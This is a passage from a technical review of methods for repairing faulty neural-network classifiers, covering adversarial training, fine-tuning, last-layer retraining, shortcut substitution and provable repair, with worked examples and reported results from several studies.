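Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) write in *Generalist++* that training against ℓ∞ attacks typically reduces robustness to ℓ2 attacks. One response is to train on several kinds of perturbation at once, which Tramèr and Boneh studied in 2019. Wang and colleagues instead train a separate copy of the network for each kind, regularly average the copies' weights, and restart each copy from the average. They report a better balance between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 robustness than earlier methods achieved. Both approaches require the engineer to list the kinds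 of attack in advance.

The guide gives the most encouraging evidence that protection carries over from one kind of test to another. It covers 40 pretrained networks, each fine-tuned with two forms of adversarial training on six small datasets, so it is closer to repair than studies that train from scratch. The five tests used clean images, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and common corruptions such as blur and snow. Networks that ranked high on one test tended to rank high on the others, with an average correlation of 0.80. On two of the six datasets, the best network was more than 80% accurate on all five tests.

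This correlation is weaker evidence than it may appear. It compares rankings, so it would be just as high if every network lost half its accuracy under ℓ1 attacks. It is also an average of absolute values, so negative correlations count as positive. It averages 0.85 for the largest networks but 0.61 for the smallest. All the networks compared had adversarial training, so the results do not show how much of their robustness to ℓ1 attacks or snow came from that training.

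Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, do include ordinary training. They worked with five detectors, which decide whether a picture of a face is real or fake, and three attack algorithms with the same ℓ∞ budget of 9/255. FGSM takes a single gradient step, PGD takes several, and FPBA targets deepfake detectors by also altering the frequencies in an image. The researchers trained each detector on two of the attacks and tested it on the third. The attack success rate, here the share of attacked images that a detector gets wrong, was lower in every case:

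- for PGD, it fell from 99.6% to 29.7%
- for FGSM, it fell from 71.7% to 29.7%
- for FPBA, it fell from 85.8% to 35.7%

Adversarial training therefore gave considerable protection against an attack algorithm not used in training, within the same budget. But the test was fairly easy, because Serrano and colleagues built the attacks on ordinarily trained detectors and reused them on the retrained ones. An attacker with access to a retrained detector could look for its remaining weaknesses.

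The CADE attacks of Cai and colleagues use a generative model to change a property of the scene, and they are much further from the training conditions. Attacks built using an ordinary ResNet-50 image classifier had the following success rates.

| Images | Attack | Ordinary VGG-16 | Adversarially trained VGG-16 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PGD | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
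| Pendulum | CADE, shadow length | 98.9% | 98.9% | 96.3% |
| Faces (CelebA) | PGD | 51.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Faces (CelebA) | CADE | 52.7% | 47.2% | 47.0% |

The comparison with the ordinary VGG-16, a different design of network, is more informative than the last column, which is the usual evidence against adversarial training. On the pendulum images, PGD attacks built on ResNet-50 also failed against the ordinary VGG-16. These attacks hardly transferred between networks, so the 0.3% has little to do with adversarial training. On the faces, where the task was to decide whether a person is young, adversarial training cut the success rate of PGD from 51.2% to 0.2% but barely affected that of CADE.

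Adversarial training also made almost no difference against random changes, which don't need a network to build the attack on. Randomly changing the shadow's length fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 in 84.2% of cases and the adversarially trained one in 83.2%. For the faces, the figures were 25.9% and 25.8%.

Results for other attacks fell in between. Shifting the colours of the pendulum images fooled the ordinary VGG-16 in 83.5% of cases and the adversarially trained one in 46.0%. Adversarial training reduced the success rate of an ℓ1 attack on VGG-16 only from 55.8% to 47.3% on the pendulum images, but from 14.4% to 0.2% on the faces. Whether protection against one norm carries over to another can therefore depend on the dataset.

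To avoid flaws in the generated images, Cai and colleagues also made random changes to the pendulum images with an exact simulator. Changing the shadow alone still caused errors, but moving the light and its shadow together caused almost none. The face images have no such simulator, and a generative model might also change how old a person looks, in which case a changed answer could be correct.

All these changes lie outside the threat model, so the training was not designed to protect against them. An engineer who suspected the shadow could add its length to the allowed changes and train on the resulting examples. CausalAdv, a defence by Zhang and colleagues, likewise starts from a causal account of what an attack exploits. Both approaches require knowledge of the failure that the training procedure does not provide.

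### When adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features

Adversarial training can also make a network depend more on the background of a picture. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show how this can happen with a linear predictor. They assume the target y is a weighted sum of core inputs plus independent noise, and that all variables are normally distributed. The other, spurious inputs correlate with the core inputs but add no information about y. With unlimited data, ordinary training gives the spurious inputs no weight.

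For a predictor with weights θ, the worst perturbation pushes the prediction further from y by ε‖θ‖. The norm of the weights is the dual of the attack's norm:

- for an ℓ∞ attack, it is the sum of the absolute weights
- for an ℓ2 attack, it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights
- for an ℓ1 attack, it is the largest absolute weight

If σ² is the ordinary mean squared error, Theorem 1 gives the mean squared error under attack as

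- σ² + 2c·ε·σ·‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖², where c = √(2/π), or about 0.80

Adversarial training of a linear predictor amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. The predictor can reduce the penalty by spreading its weight over more inputs, including spurious ones.

Suppose y = x₁ + noise of variance 1, and x₂ is a copy of x₁ with added noise of variance 0.2. Without an attack, predicting y from x₁ alone gives an error of 1, and giving each input a weight of 1/2 gives 1.05. With an attack budget of 0.5, using x₁ alone gives an error of 2.05 under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Splitting the weight equally lowers the error to 1.52 under ℓ1 attacks and 1.75 under ℓ2 attacks, because the attacker has to divide the budget between the two inputs. It raises the error to 2.12 under ℓ∞ attacks, because the attacker can change each input by the full 0.5.

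The result also depends on the scale of the spurious input, x₂. If x₂ is recorded in units that make it three times as large, a weight of 1/6 has the same effect on the prediction as before, and the sum of the weights falls to 2/3. The error under ℓ∞ attacks is then 1.71, so splitting the weight between x₁ and x₂ reduces the error under attack here too. In a new domain where x₂ varies as much as before but is unrelated to x₁, the split predictor has an ordinary error of 1.55, versus 1 for the predictor that uses only x₁.

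Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two core inputs and three spurious ones. The spurious inputs' share of the weight grew with the attack budget under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, but under ℓ∞ attacks it grew only when the spurious inputs had a larger scale than the core ones.

The formula also applies to the engine, although the sensor there carries information of its own. In the training data, the standard deviation is 2 for the sensor voltage and 1 for the load, so an ℓ∞ attack of a given size disturbs the sensor less relative to its spread. The table shows the weights that minimise the error under ℓ∞ attacks of different sizes, and the ordinary errors of the resulting predictors.

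| Attack budget ε | Weights on x₁, x₂, x₃ | Error, old sensor | Error, new sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.50, 0.50, −0.50 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.47, 0.47, −0.41 | 0.51 | 3.38 |
| 0.42 | 0.33, 0.33, 0 | 0.78 | 3.00 |
| 0.73 | 0, 0.33, 0 | 1.11 | 3.78 |

A small budget hardly changes the error with the reversed sensor, and a moderate one lowers it slightly. With a large budget, the predictor uses only the sensor and not the load, which is the true cause of the temperature. No budget in the table brings the error near 1, which is the causal predictor's error with either sensor.

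Moayeri and colleagues tested whether real networks behave like this by comparing 20 adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones of the same size. They trained one network for each combination of two sizes, two norms and five attack budgets. One test, ImageNet-9, pastes objects onto backgrounds taken either from pictures of the same class or from random ones. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than the ordinary networks did, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks did. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

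They also used Waterbirds, in which 95% of the training pictures show water birds over water or land birds over land. All ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary networks did. The researchers retrained only the last layer, so the difference comes from features the networks had already learned.

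Adversarial training lowers overall accuracy, which makes other comparisons harder to interpret. In these tests, the largest ℓ2 budget reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 75.8% to 56.1%. Moayeri and colleagues accounted for this by dividing accuracy on each altered dataset by accuracy on ImageNet. The ratio stayed roughly constant for blurred and noisy pictures, in which objects and backgrounds are degraded equally, but fell for ObjectNet, a collection of household objects in unusual settings. ObjectNet also varies viewpoint and rotation, so unlike ImageNet-9, it doesn't isolate the effect of backgrounds.

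The evidence is clearer for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞ training. In further tests on wider networks, ℓ∞ training sometimes reduced reliance on backgrounds, which the theory does not explain. The theorem also treats core and spurious features as separate inputs, but in a photograph an object's colour and shape occupy the same pixels. The results do not show how briefly applying adversarial training to repair an existing network would affect it, because all 20 networks were trained adversarially from the start.

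### Deepfakes, bird sounds and other new domains

Serrano and colleagues trained their detectors on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated videos, and also tested them on Celeb-DF-V2, which uses a different face-swapping method. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the five detectors and three attacks. Each attack was generated using an ordinarily trained detector of the same design as its target.

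| Training | Same dataset | New dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 53.0% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 58.4% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 66.1% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 47.5% |
| All three attacks | 1.1% | 59.1% |
| All three, built on all five detectors | 5.2% | 57.3% |

Every form of adversarial training helped a great deal on the original dataset, but only training on FPBA lowered the attacks' success rate on the new one. The rate rose there even after the most varied training. Serrano and colleagues suggest that the detectors had overfitted to the traces that attacks leave in images from the original dataset.

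On the new dataset, the ordinary detectors under attack were already doing about as badly as random guessing, which would be wrong 50% of the time on equal numbers of real and fake pictures. The attack success rate may also include pictures that a detector would have misclassified without any attack. By Serrano and colleagues' relative measure, the attack mitigation rate, PGD training helped slightly on the new dataset (10.3%) even though the average success rate rose.

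Without an attack, the adversarially trained detectors did better on the new dataset than the ordinary ones. They had an 81.7% to 82.9% chance of ranking a random fake picture above a random real one, depending on the training, compared with 79.8% for the ordinary detectors. Adversarial training can therefore improve performance on unattacked pictures in a new domain even when its protection against attacks does not carry over.

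*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger benefit of this kind. The researchers trained networks to identify bird species from recordings that each focused on one bird, then tested them on continuous recordings from fixed microphones, with wind, other birds and different equipment. Averaged over seven test datasets, adversarial training raised mean average precision (on a scale of 0 to 1) from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for another. The largest gain, from 0.25 to 0.32, came on a dataset with heavy background noise and overlapping calls.

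Gains tended to be larger where the test recordings differed more from the training recordings. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the more successful form of adversarial training and 0.75 for the other, but these numbers are uncertain because they come from only seven datasets. The method also perturbed the network's weights during training, so the gains may not come entirely from the altered recordings.

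The same training helped with natural changes that it did not target, but it failed against stronger attacks, even within its own budget. Heinrich and colleagues trained the networks with single-step attacks and a budget of 0.1. When they tested the networks with ten-step PGD attacks aimed at the predictions, a budget of 0.05 was enough to cut performance to less than 1% of its original level.

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, also provides evidence for adversarial training. It found a positive correlation between robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and accuracy on variants of that dataset. However, networks that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, so the correlation does not show that adversarial training caused the higher accuracy on the variants.

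The kind of shift may explain why these results differ. Wind or a different microphone changes the whole recording without necessarily reversing what any sound indicates about the species, but a water bird over land breaks an association that the network has learned. The largest gains come from the first kind of shift and the clearest harm from the second, although none of these studies varied the kind of shift while keeping the task and training the same.

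### Why small perturbations work

Researchers disagree about what causes the failure, and therefore about whether adversarial training removes the cause. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks use patterns that do predict the label but that a small perturbation can alter. In one experiment, they perturbed pictures to make a network choose a wrong class, relabelled the pictures with that class and trained a new network on them. The new network learned to classify ordinary pictures correctly, although its training labels looked wrong to a person. On this account, adversarial training removes useful but fragile information, which would help explain why it lowers accuracy.

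Vares and Johnson's argument fits better with a different explanation, proposed by Zhang and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues, that attacks exploit spurious correlations. If that were the whole explanation, training that made a network more robust should also make it rely less on spurious features, but Moayeri and colleagues found that it made networks rely more on backgrounds.

They also tested the idea by adding a spurious feature to CIFAR-10. They tinted most pictures in five of the classes red and most in the other five green, gave the remaining pictures the opposite tint, and trained ordinary networks on them. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, provided that the test pictures were tinted the same way. The benefit was up to four times as large under attack as without one. Real backgrounds had a similar effect in ImageNet-9.

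Moayeri and colleagues conclude only that the spurious-correlation account is incomplete. They acknowledge that the features that helped in their tests may not be the ones that make networks vulnerable. A tiny perturbation cannot easily remove a tint over the whole picture, but it might easily remove another spurious feature.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that superposition causes adversarial examples. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them slightly overlapping directions. This works because few features are usually active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If fifty features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating each by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the target's apparent activation.

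In tests on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them, making the features rarer increased superposition. The networks generally became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition increased, although vulnerability dipped when features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so the evidence for ResNet-18 is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. The autoencoders reproduced the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately than that of standard ones, which is expected if adversarially trained networks have less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the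 last stage from 126 to 351. Both findings fit the theory, but they don't show how much of ResNet-18's vulnerability, if any, superposition causes.

If superposition is a major cause of adversarial vulnerability, adversarial training does more than its critics acknowledge, because it reduces the overlap between features that small perturbations exploit. The network would then be able to represent fewer features. Less overlap would still not stop the pendulum network from using the shadow's length, because a shadow can be a distinct feature and still be the wrong one to use.

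## Fine-tuning a classifier on its failures, compared with repairs that carry a proof

Fine-tuning needs a repair set but, unlike adversarial training, no attack algorithm or threat model. The critics' argument applies most directly to fine-tuning because the repair set is its only source of information about the fault.

### The fine-tuning objective

If the repair set consists of n inputs xᵢ with correct outputs yᵢ, fine-tuning looks for weights θ that achieve

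- min over θ, starting from θ₀, of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(θ, xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f is the network, ℓ is its error on one example and θ₀ are the original weights. This is the ordinary training objective with different data. The old network enters only as the starting point, so the objective contains no reward for keeping its correct behaviour or for correcting failures outside the repair set.

The engine with the reversed sensor shows how much freedom this leaves. Suppose the repair set is a single engine with a load of 1, a voltage of −0.8, a supply disturbance of 0.5 and a temperature of 1.4. The trained weights (0.5, 0.5, −0.5) predict −0.15, which is 1.55 too low. The fine-tuning error is zero for any weights that satisfy

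- w₁ − 0.8w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1.4

One equation in three unknowns has infinitely many solutions. The table lists four of them, with the mean squared error of each on all engines with the old sensor and on all engines with the new one.

| Weights changed | New weights | Error, old sensor | Error, new sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the repair) | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| All three, by gradient descent | 1.32, −0.16, −0.09 | 1.45 | 1.02 |
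| Load only | 2.05, 0.5, −0.5 | 2.90 | 2.80 |
| Voltage only | 0.5, −1.44, −0.5 | 15.5 | 6.89 |
| Disturbance only | 0.5, 0.5, 2.6 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Gradient descent stops at whichever of these solutions is closest to the starting weights, because the gradient of the squared error is the input multiplied by −2(y − ŷ), so every step moves the weights along the line (1, −0.8, 0.5). On the new sensor, the solution it reaches has an error almost as low as the causal predictor's.

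The result would have been different for an engine with a load of 0.2, a voltage of 1, a disturbance of 2 and a temperature of 1. The original prediction is 1.4 too low, and because the voltage is positive this time, gradient descent raises the weight on the voltage, making the network depend more on the sensor that caused the failure. The new weights are about (0.56, 0.78, 0.06). The prediction for this engine is now exactly right, but the error across all engines with the new sensor rises from 3.50 to 5.95.

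A larger repair set narrows the range of solutions that fine-tuning can reach. With many engines, all with the new sensor, fine-tuning approaches the retrained predictor described earlier, which relies on the sensor with the sign reversed. But deep networks have so many weights that even a fairly large repair set leaves them mostly unconstrained. When Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet on 752 photographs from nine classes, the correct class had to outscore eight others on each photograph, which gives 6,016 conditions on 727,626 parameters. The solution that training reaches then depends on the step size, the number of examples per step and the stopping point, all unrelated to the fault.

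### Forgetting

The first two repairs in the engine example nearly tripled the error on old engines. When a network loses earlier abilities through training on new data, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting, and drawdown measures the loss.

Fu and Li show how much fine-tuning on failures can reduce a classifier's accuracy. They fine-tuned a digit classifier with 98.0% test accuracy until it correctly classified a chosen set of digits it had misread. Accuracy fell to 97.6% with 10 digits in the repair set, 78.6% with 20, 67.0% with 50 and 81.9% with 100. Retraining with access to the original training data corrected the same digits and left accuracy between 98.1% and 99.0%. The network could therefore learn the corrections without forgetting, and the damage came from training without the old data. On photographs, fine-tuning on 50 failures similarly reduced accuracy from 83.1% to 66.9%.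 Retraining reduced it only to 82.1%, but corrected just 96% of the failures in the time allowed.

An engineer without the old data can limit forgetting by changing the network less. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested a form of fine-tuning that altered one layer, penalised large changes and stopped when accuracy began to fall on a held-out quarter of the repair set. It caused no drawdown on SqueezeNet, but the network still classified at most 28% of the repair set correctly, up from about 18%.

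### Feature distortion

Fine-tuning can also reduce a network's accuracy on inputs unlike those in the repair set, even if accuracy on familiar inputs improves. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) explains this by dividing a network into its last layer, called the head, and the earlier layers, which turn the input into features. Full fine-tuning changes both parts, while linear probing changes only the head.

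In a small linear network with two inputs, s and t, the head multiplies a single feature, b₁s + b₂t, by v. The correct output is 2s + 2t. Both b₁ and b₂ start at 1, so the feature needs no change and the correct value of v is 2. The head starts at v = 0, and t is 0 in every training example. Linear probing raises v to 2, which makes the network correct on all inputs.

Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together, and the training error reaches zero when v × b₁ = 2. With very small steps, this happens at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. Because t was always zero in training, the gradient for b₂ was also zero and b₂ stayed at 1, so the network outputs 1.25 instead of 2 for an input with s = 0 and t = 1. The head has adapted to a feature that changed in one direction but not the other, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion. They prove for larger linear networks that, if the original features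 are good enough and the head starts far from its ideal value, the error outside the span of the training data never falls below a positive bound during fine-tuning, so stopping early does not help.

They then fine-tuned image networks on several datasets and tested them on ten shifted ones, such as photographs for a network fine-tuned on sketches. The table gives average accuracies.

| Method | Same distribution | Shifted distribution |
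|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from three of the ten datasets, which have gaps of 18 to 24 points each. Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on the two datasets whose makers had tried to reproduce the original distribution. It also did better when the pretrained features were poorer, as the theory allows. The features moved in the predicted direction, but not by much. In one test, fine-tuning shifted the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167.

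These experiments attach a new head to a pretrained network, whereas a repair usually keeps the old head. The theorem depends on a poor starting head, so distortion should be a smaller danger in a repair than these averages suggest. The two-step method in the last row of the table also suggests this. It is still fine-tuning, but it trains the head first, which reduced the movement of the features about twentyfold in the same test. It also had the best average accuracy on both kinds of data.

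A larger study, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), found the reverse of the earlier ranking under domain shift. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues produced 231 models from one vision transformer, using seven fine-tuning methods and six datasets. To test domain shift, they fine-tuned on one style of picture, such as clip art, and tested on the others. Full fine-tuning reached 73% on average and linear probing only 61%.

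The two studies used different networks, and Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues report the best accuracy reached at any point during fine-tuning. Reporting the best accuracy does not explain the reversal by itself, because Kumar and colleagues also tried selecting their models on the shifted data, and linear probing was still more accurate than fine-tuning, at 67.1% against 61.3%. More likely, features learned from ordinary photographs were not good enough for quick drawings and infographics, and the theory does not predict an advantage for linear probing when the features are poor. Neither study tested this explanation directly, so an engineer can't know in advance whether leaving the features unchanged will help under a particular shift.

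In the 2025 study, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues also attacked the models during fine-tuning, using PGD with a budget of 1/255. On Caltech256, an image dataset with 256 categories, ordinary accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy under attack rose to about 25% at step 400, then fell to about 10%. They attribute the fall to the network increasingly using features that predict the label but that small perturbations can alter. This explanation fits the timing, but they did not identify those features.

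The choice of weights to update also affected the trade-off. The researchers scored each method by the area under its curve of accuracy against robustness. On CIFAR-10, updating only the bias terms, the constants that neurons add to their sums, scored 0.21, while full fine-tuning scored 0.11. On Caltech256, the best method added small trainable modules inside the network and scored 0.34, compared with 0.26 for full fine-tuning.

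### Retraining only the last layer

If a network has learned the right features but weighs them badly, an engineer can repair it without changing the features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) argues that this is often the case. Its method, Deep Feature Reweighting, retrains only the last layer, using a small set of examples in which the spurious feature is not correlated with the label.

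Suppose a classifier has to tell city cars from country cars. One of its features responds to the shape of the car and points to the right class in 90% of the training pictures. Another responds to the background and points to the right class in 95% of them. If the two features' errors are independent, the best last layer gives shape a weight of ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2 and background a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9. Because background has the larger weight, it determines the output whenever the two features point to different classes. The classifier is therefore right on every car in front of its usual background and wrong on every other car.

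The engineer now retrains the last layer on pictures in which each type of car appears equally often in front of each background. In this set, the background doesn't help predict the type of car, so its weight drops to zero. Accuracy becomes 90% whatever the background. On data like the original training pictures, this is down from 95% overall, but up from 0% in the worst group, cars in front of an unusual background.

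Ordinary training on well-chosen data removes the fault without a causal model, as it did for the engines retrained on an equal mix of sensors. This counts against the critics' argument. However, the engineer uses causal knowledge to decide to balance the backgrounds, and someone has to label the background of every picture in the set.

The method also depends on the network having already learned the right features. If the shape feature had been right only 60% of the time, retraining could not have done better than 60%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the method on realistic medical data and found that it can improve accuracy in the worst groups, but that the retrained classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations. This could happen, for example, if a single feature responds to both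 the disease and something that usually accompanies it, because the last layer can then only keep or discard the two together.

### Shortcut substitution

Balancing one spurious feature can make the classifier worse if there is a second. If the car classifier also has a feature that responds to objects near the car, and this feature too points to the right class in 95% of the training pictures, the classifier gives shape a weight of 2.2 and background and object weights of 2.9 each. When only the object is misleading, the object and background cancel out and shape decides the class, so accuracy on those pictures is 90%.

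After the engineer balances the backgrounds and retrains the last layer, nothing offsets the object's influence on the classifier. When the object and the shape conflict, the classifier always follows the object, so accuracy on pictures with a misleading object falls from 90% to zero. Accuracy on pictures where only the background is misleading rises from 90% to 100%, so an engineer who tested only those pictures would report a perfect repair.

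Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in real networks in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Earlier researchers had assumed that the training data contained only one shortcut, meaning an unintended decision rule that fails on new data. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset in which they could control the background and a co-occurring object separately, and also tested networks on ImageNet. On both, methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, mitigates several shortcuts without increasing reliance on others.

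More recent work suggests that a model trained with several shortcuts relies on them unequally. *MiMu* (2025) describes training models on ImageNet-9 pictures with different shortcuts built in. Models trained with the background shortcut did worst, those trained with a watermark did better, and those trained with both fell in between, apparently because they relied partly on the watermark instead of the background. If so, removing only the watermark could make the model rely more on the background.

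*Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that, in tests on UrbanCars, correcting a network's internal state removed background shortcuts somewhat more completely than shortcuts based on co-occurring objects. It suggests that this is because information about an object occupies fewer units and interacts more with the features of the car itself.

A model that loses one shortcut doesn't always replace it with another. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some of their spurious correlations, its accuracy on others more than doubled. But a test for the removed shortcut can't detect a replacement, so engineers also need to test for other shortcuts.

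### Repair as a linear programme

Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee correct outputs even on the repair set, because training may stop before every listed failure is fixed. Provable repair addresses this weakness. The engineer specifies which outputs are acceptable for which inputs, and an algorithm either finds weights that satisfy the specification or shows that none exist in its search space.

The obstacle is that each weight affects both the size of a neuron's output and which inputs activate the neuron. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these two effects by giving the network two copies of its weights. The first copy determines only which neurons are active. The second computes the output, using the neurons that the first copy activated. When the copies are identical, the new network behaves exactly like the old one.

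The repair changes a single layer of the second copy. The set of active neurons for each input then stays fixed, so the output is a linear function of the changes. Sotoudeh and Thakur's toy network outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. Suppose the specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 for the first input and between −0.2 and 0 for the second. If d₂ and d₃ are the changes to two first-layer weights and d₄ is the change to a bias term, the new outputs are

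- for the input 0.5: −0.5 − 0.5d₂
- for the input 1.5: −1 − 1.5d₂ + 1.5d₃ + d₄

The requirements become linear inequalities. The smallest change that satisfies them, measured by the sum of absolute changes, can be found by solving a linear programme, which standard software does efficiently. The solution here is d₂ = 0.6, d₃ ≈ 1.13 and d₄ = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. For a classifier, the inequalities require the correct class to score at least as high as every other class.

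If the inequalities have no solution, the software proves that they have none. With all 752 photographs in the repair set, the method found a repair in seven of SqueezeNet's ten repairable layers, proved that no repair existed in two others, and ran out of time on the remaining one.

### Single points and whole regions

A guarantee at two points leaves the inputs between them unconstrained. The original toy network is continuous and outputs −1 for the input 1. In the repaired network, the output approaches −1.6 as the input rises towards 1 and about −0.47 as the input falls towards 1. The repair meets its specification but creates a jump at 1, halfway between the two repaired inputs. Fu and Li criticise the two-copy design for such discontinuities.

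Sotoudeh and Thakur's method can also repair a whole region, which contains infinitely many inputs. Suppose the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. The repair cannot move the bend in the network's graph at 1, because the first copy of the weights fixes its position. The graph is therefore a straight line from 0.5 to 1 and another from 1 to 1.5. A straight line stays within limits if both its ends do, so four inequalities are enough for the whole region. Changing only d₂, to −0.2, satisfies them.

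The same argument works with more inputs, and the algorithm then checks the corners of every patch on which the network is linear. The number of patches grows quickly with the dimension of the region. In practice, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired networks on lines and two-dimensional slices of the input space.

### Provable repair against fine-tuning

Provable repair corrected every image in the set of 752 photographs and in smaller subsets of it, with a drawdown of 1.1% to 5.3% if the engineer chose the best layer. Fine-tuning also corrected every image, but with a drawdown of 8.2% to 15.4%. The experiment did not measure generalisation, because the photographs have nothing in common that a repair could carry over to other images.

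The digit classifier that fails in fog does allow such a measure. Each item in its repair set was a line from a clean digit to the same digit in fog, covering every amount of fog in between. Provable repair guaranteed the right label along the whole line, while fine-tuning used points sampled from it. The table gives the drawdown on clean digits and the gain in accuracy on new foggy digits, both in percentage points.

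| Repair | Drawdown, 10 lines | Gain, 10 lines | Drawdown, 100 lines | Gain, 100 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provable, second layer | 1.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 | 42.9 |
| Provable, third layer | 5.7 | 32.1 | 5.9 | 46.0 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 56.0 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 37.7 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 3.2 | 60.0 |

With 10 lines, provable repair was better on both generalisation and drawdown. With 100 lines, fine-tuning at the lower learning rate generalised much better, and its drawdown lay between those of the two provable repairs. Sotoudeh and Thakur say that fine-tuning generalised slightly better but had higher drawdown, yet their figures for 100 lines are more favourable to it. The experiment counts against fine-tuning because the results were unreliable. A fivefold change in the learning rate changed the drawdown tenfold, and with 50 lines the higher rate never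 produced a working network.

Their third test used a collision-avoidance network that sometimes broke a safety rule. The researchers repaired it on ten two-dimensional slices, then tested it on 5,466 other inputs where it had broken the rule and the same number where it had not. Provable repair corrected 5,176 of the violations and introduced no new ones. Fine-tuning corrected 5,250 but made the network wrong on 650 inputs it had previously gotten right, and increased the number of errors on the sampled repair points from 3 to 181.

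Cautious, single-layer fine-tuning did surprisingly well here. Applied to either of the last two layers, it corrected all 5,466 violations with a drawdown below 1%, but it left at least 10 errors among the sampled repair points. A method without a guarantee can thus generalise better than one with a guarantee, because the guarantee covers only the repair set.

### Local patches

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, minimises the change in the network's behaviour instead of the change in its weights. It leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the output of a small patch network to the original network's output. The patch combines a linear correction with a second part that outputs 1 on the linear region containing the failure and drops rapidly to 0 outside it, so the correction applies only in and very near that region.

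In Fu and Li's example, the output should lie between 0 and 2 for two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, but the network outputs 2.6 when both are 0.9. On the faulty region, the network computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. Fu and Li use a linear programme to look for the smallest correction that brings the whole region within the limits. Their correction, −(x₁ + x₂)/2, lowers the output at that point to 1.7 and keeps the region at or below 2. However, it also lowers the output at one corner of the region from 0 to −0.3, which is below the lower limit. Multiplying the output by two thirds instead would meet both limits without making the largest change any bigger. Fu and Li prove that a sufficiently steep patch leaves every non-adjacent region unchanged, doesn't make any correct neighbouring region incorrect and doesn't undo earlier patches.

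In tests on a simplified collision-avoidance network with 97.9% accuracy, patching up to 87 faulty regions left accuracy between 97.8% and 98.1%. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, which changed the first hidden layer, reduced accuracy to between 83.1% and 89.6%. In two of four runs, it also made 8% of the correct regions wrong in the mirror-image situation, where the other aircraft approaches from the opposite side.

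The digit experiment shows the drawback of local repair. Fu and Li took their failures from the 10,000 test digits, so correcting 100 of them should raise test accuracy by one percentage point even if nothing else changes. With 100 patches, REASSURE raised accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%. With 50 it reached 98.5%, and with 20 it reached 98.2%. To the precision of these figures, the repair corrected only the listed digits. Each patch fixes its own case and leaves the network's behavior elsewhere unchanged. Critics attribute the same result to conventional repair, although REASSURE's repair comes with a proof.

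Fu and Li's method can also patch the features in a later layer. This might correct other inputs with similar features, but the method then no longer guarantees that the patch's effects stay local in the input space. On photographs, 50 such patches lowered accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%.

### A fairness repair with a guarantee

A specification can describe a much larger set of inputs than a patch does. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents PROF, which repairs networks whose decision about a person changes when only a protected attribute changes, such as gender, race or age. For each person in the repair set, the repaired network must give the same decision to the whole group of people who differ from that person only in protected attributes, including that person. An optional, looser definition of this group also allows one other attribute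 to differ slightly.

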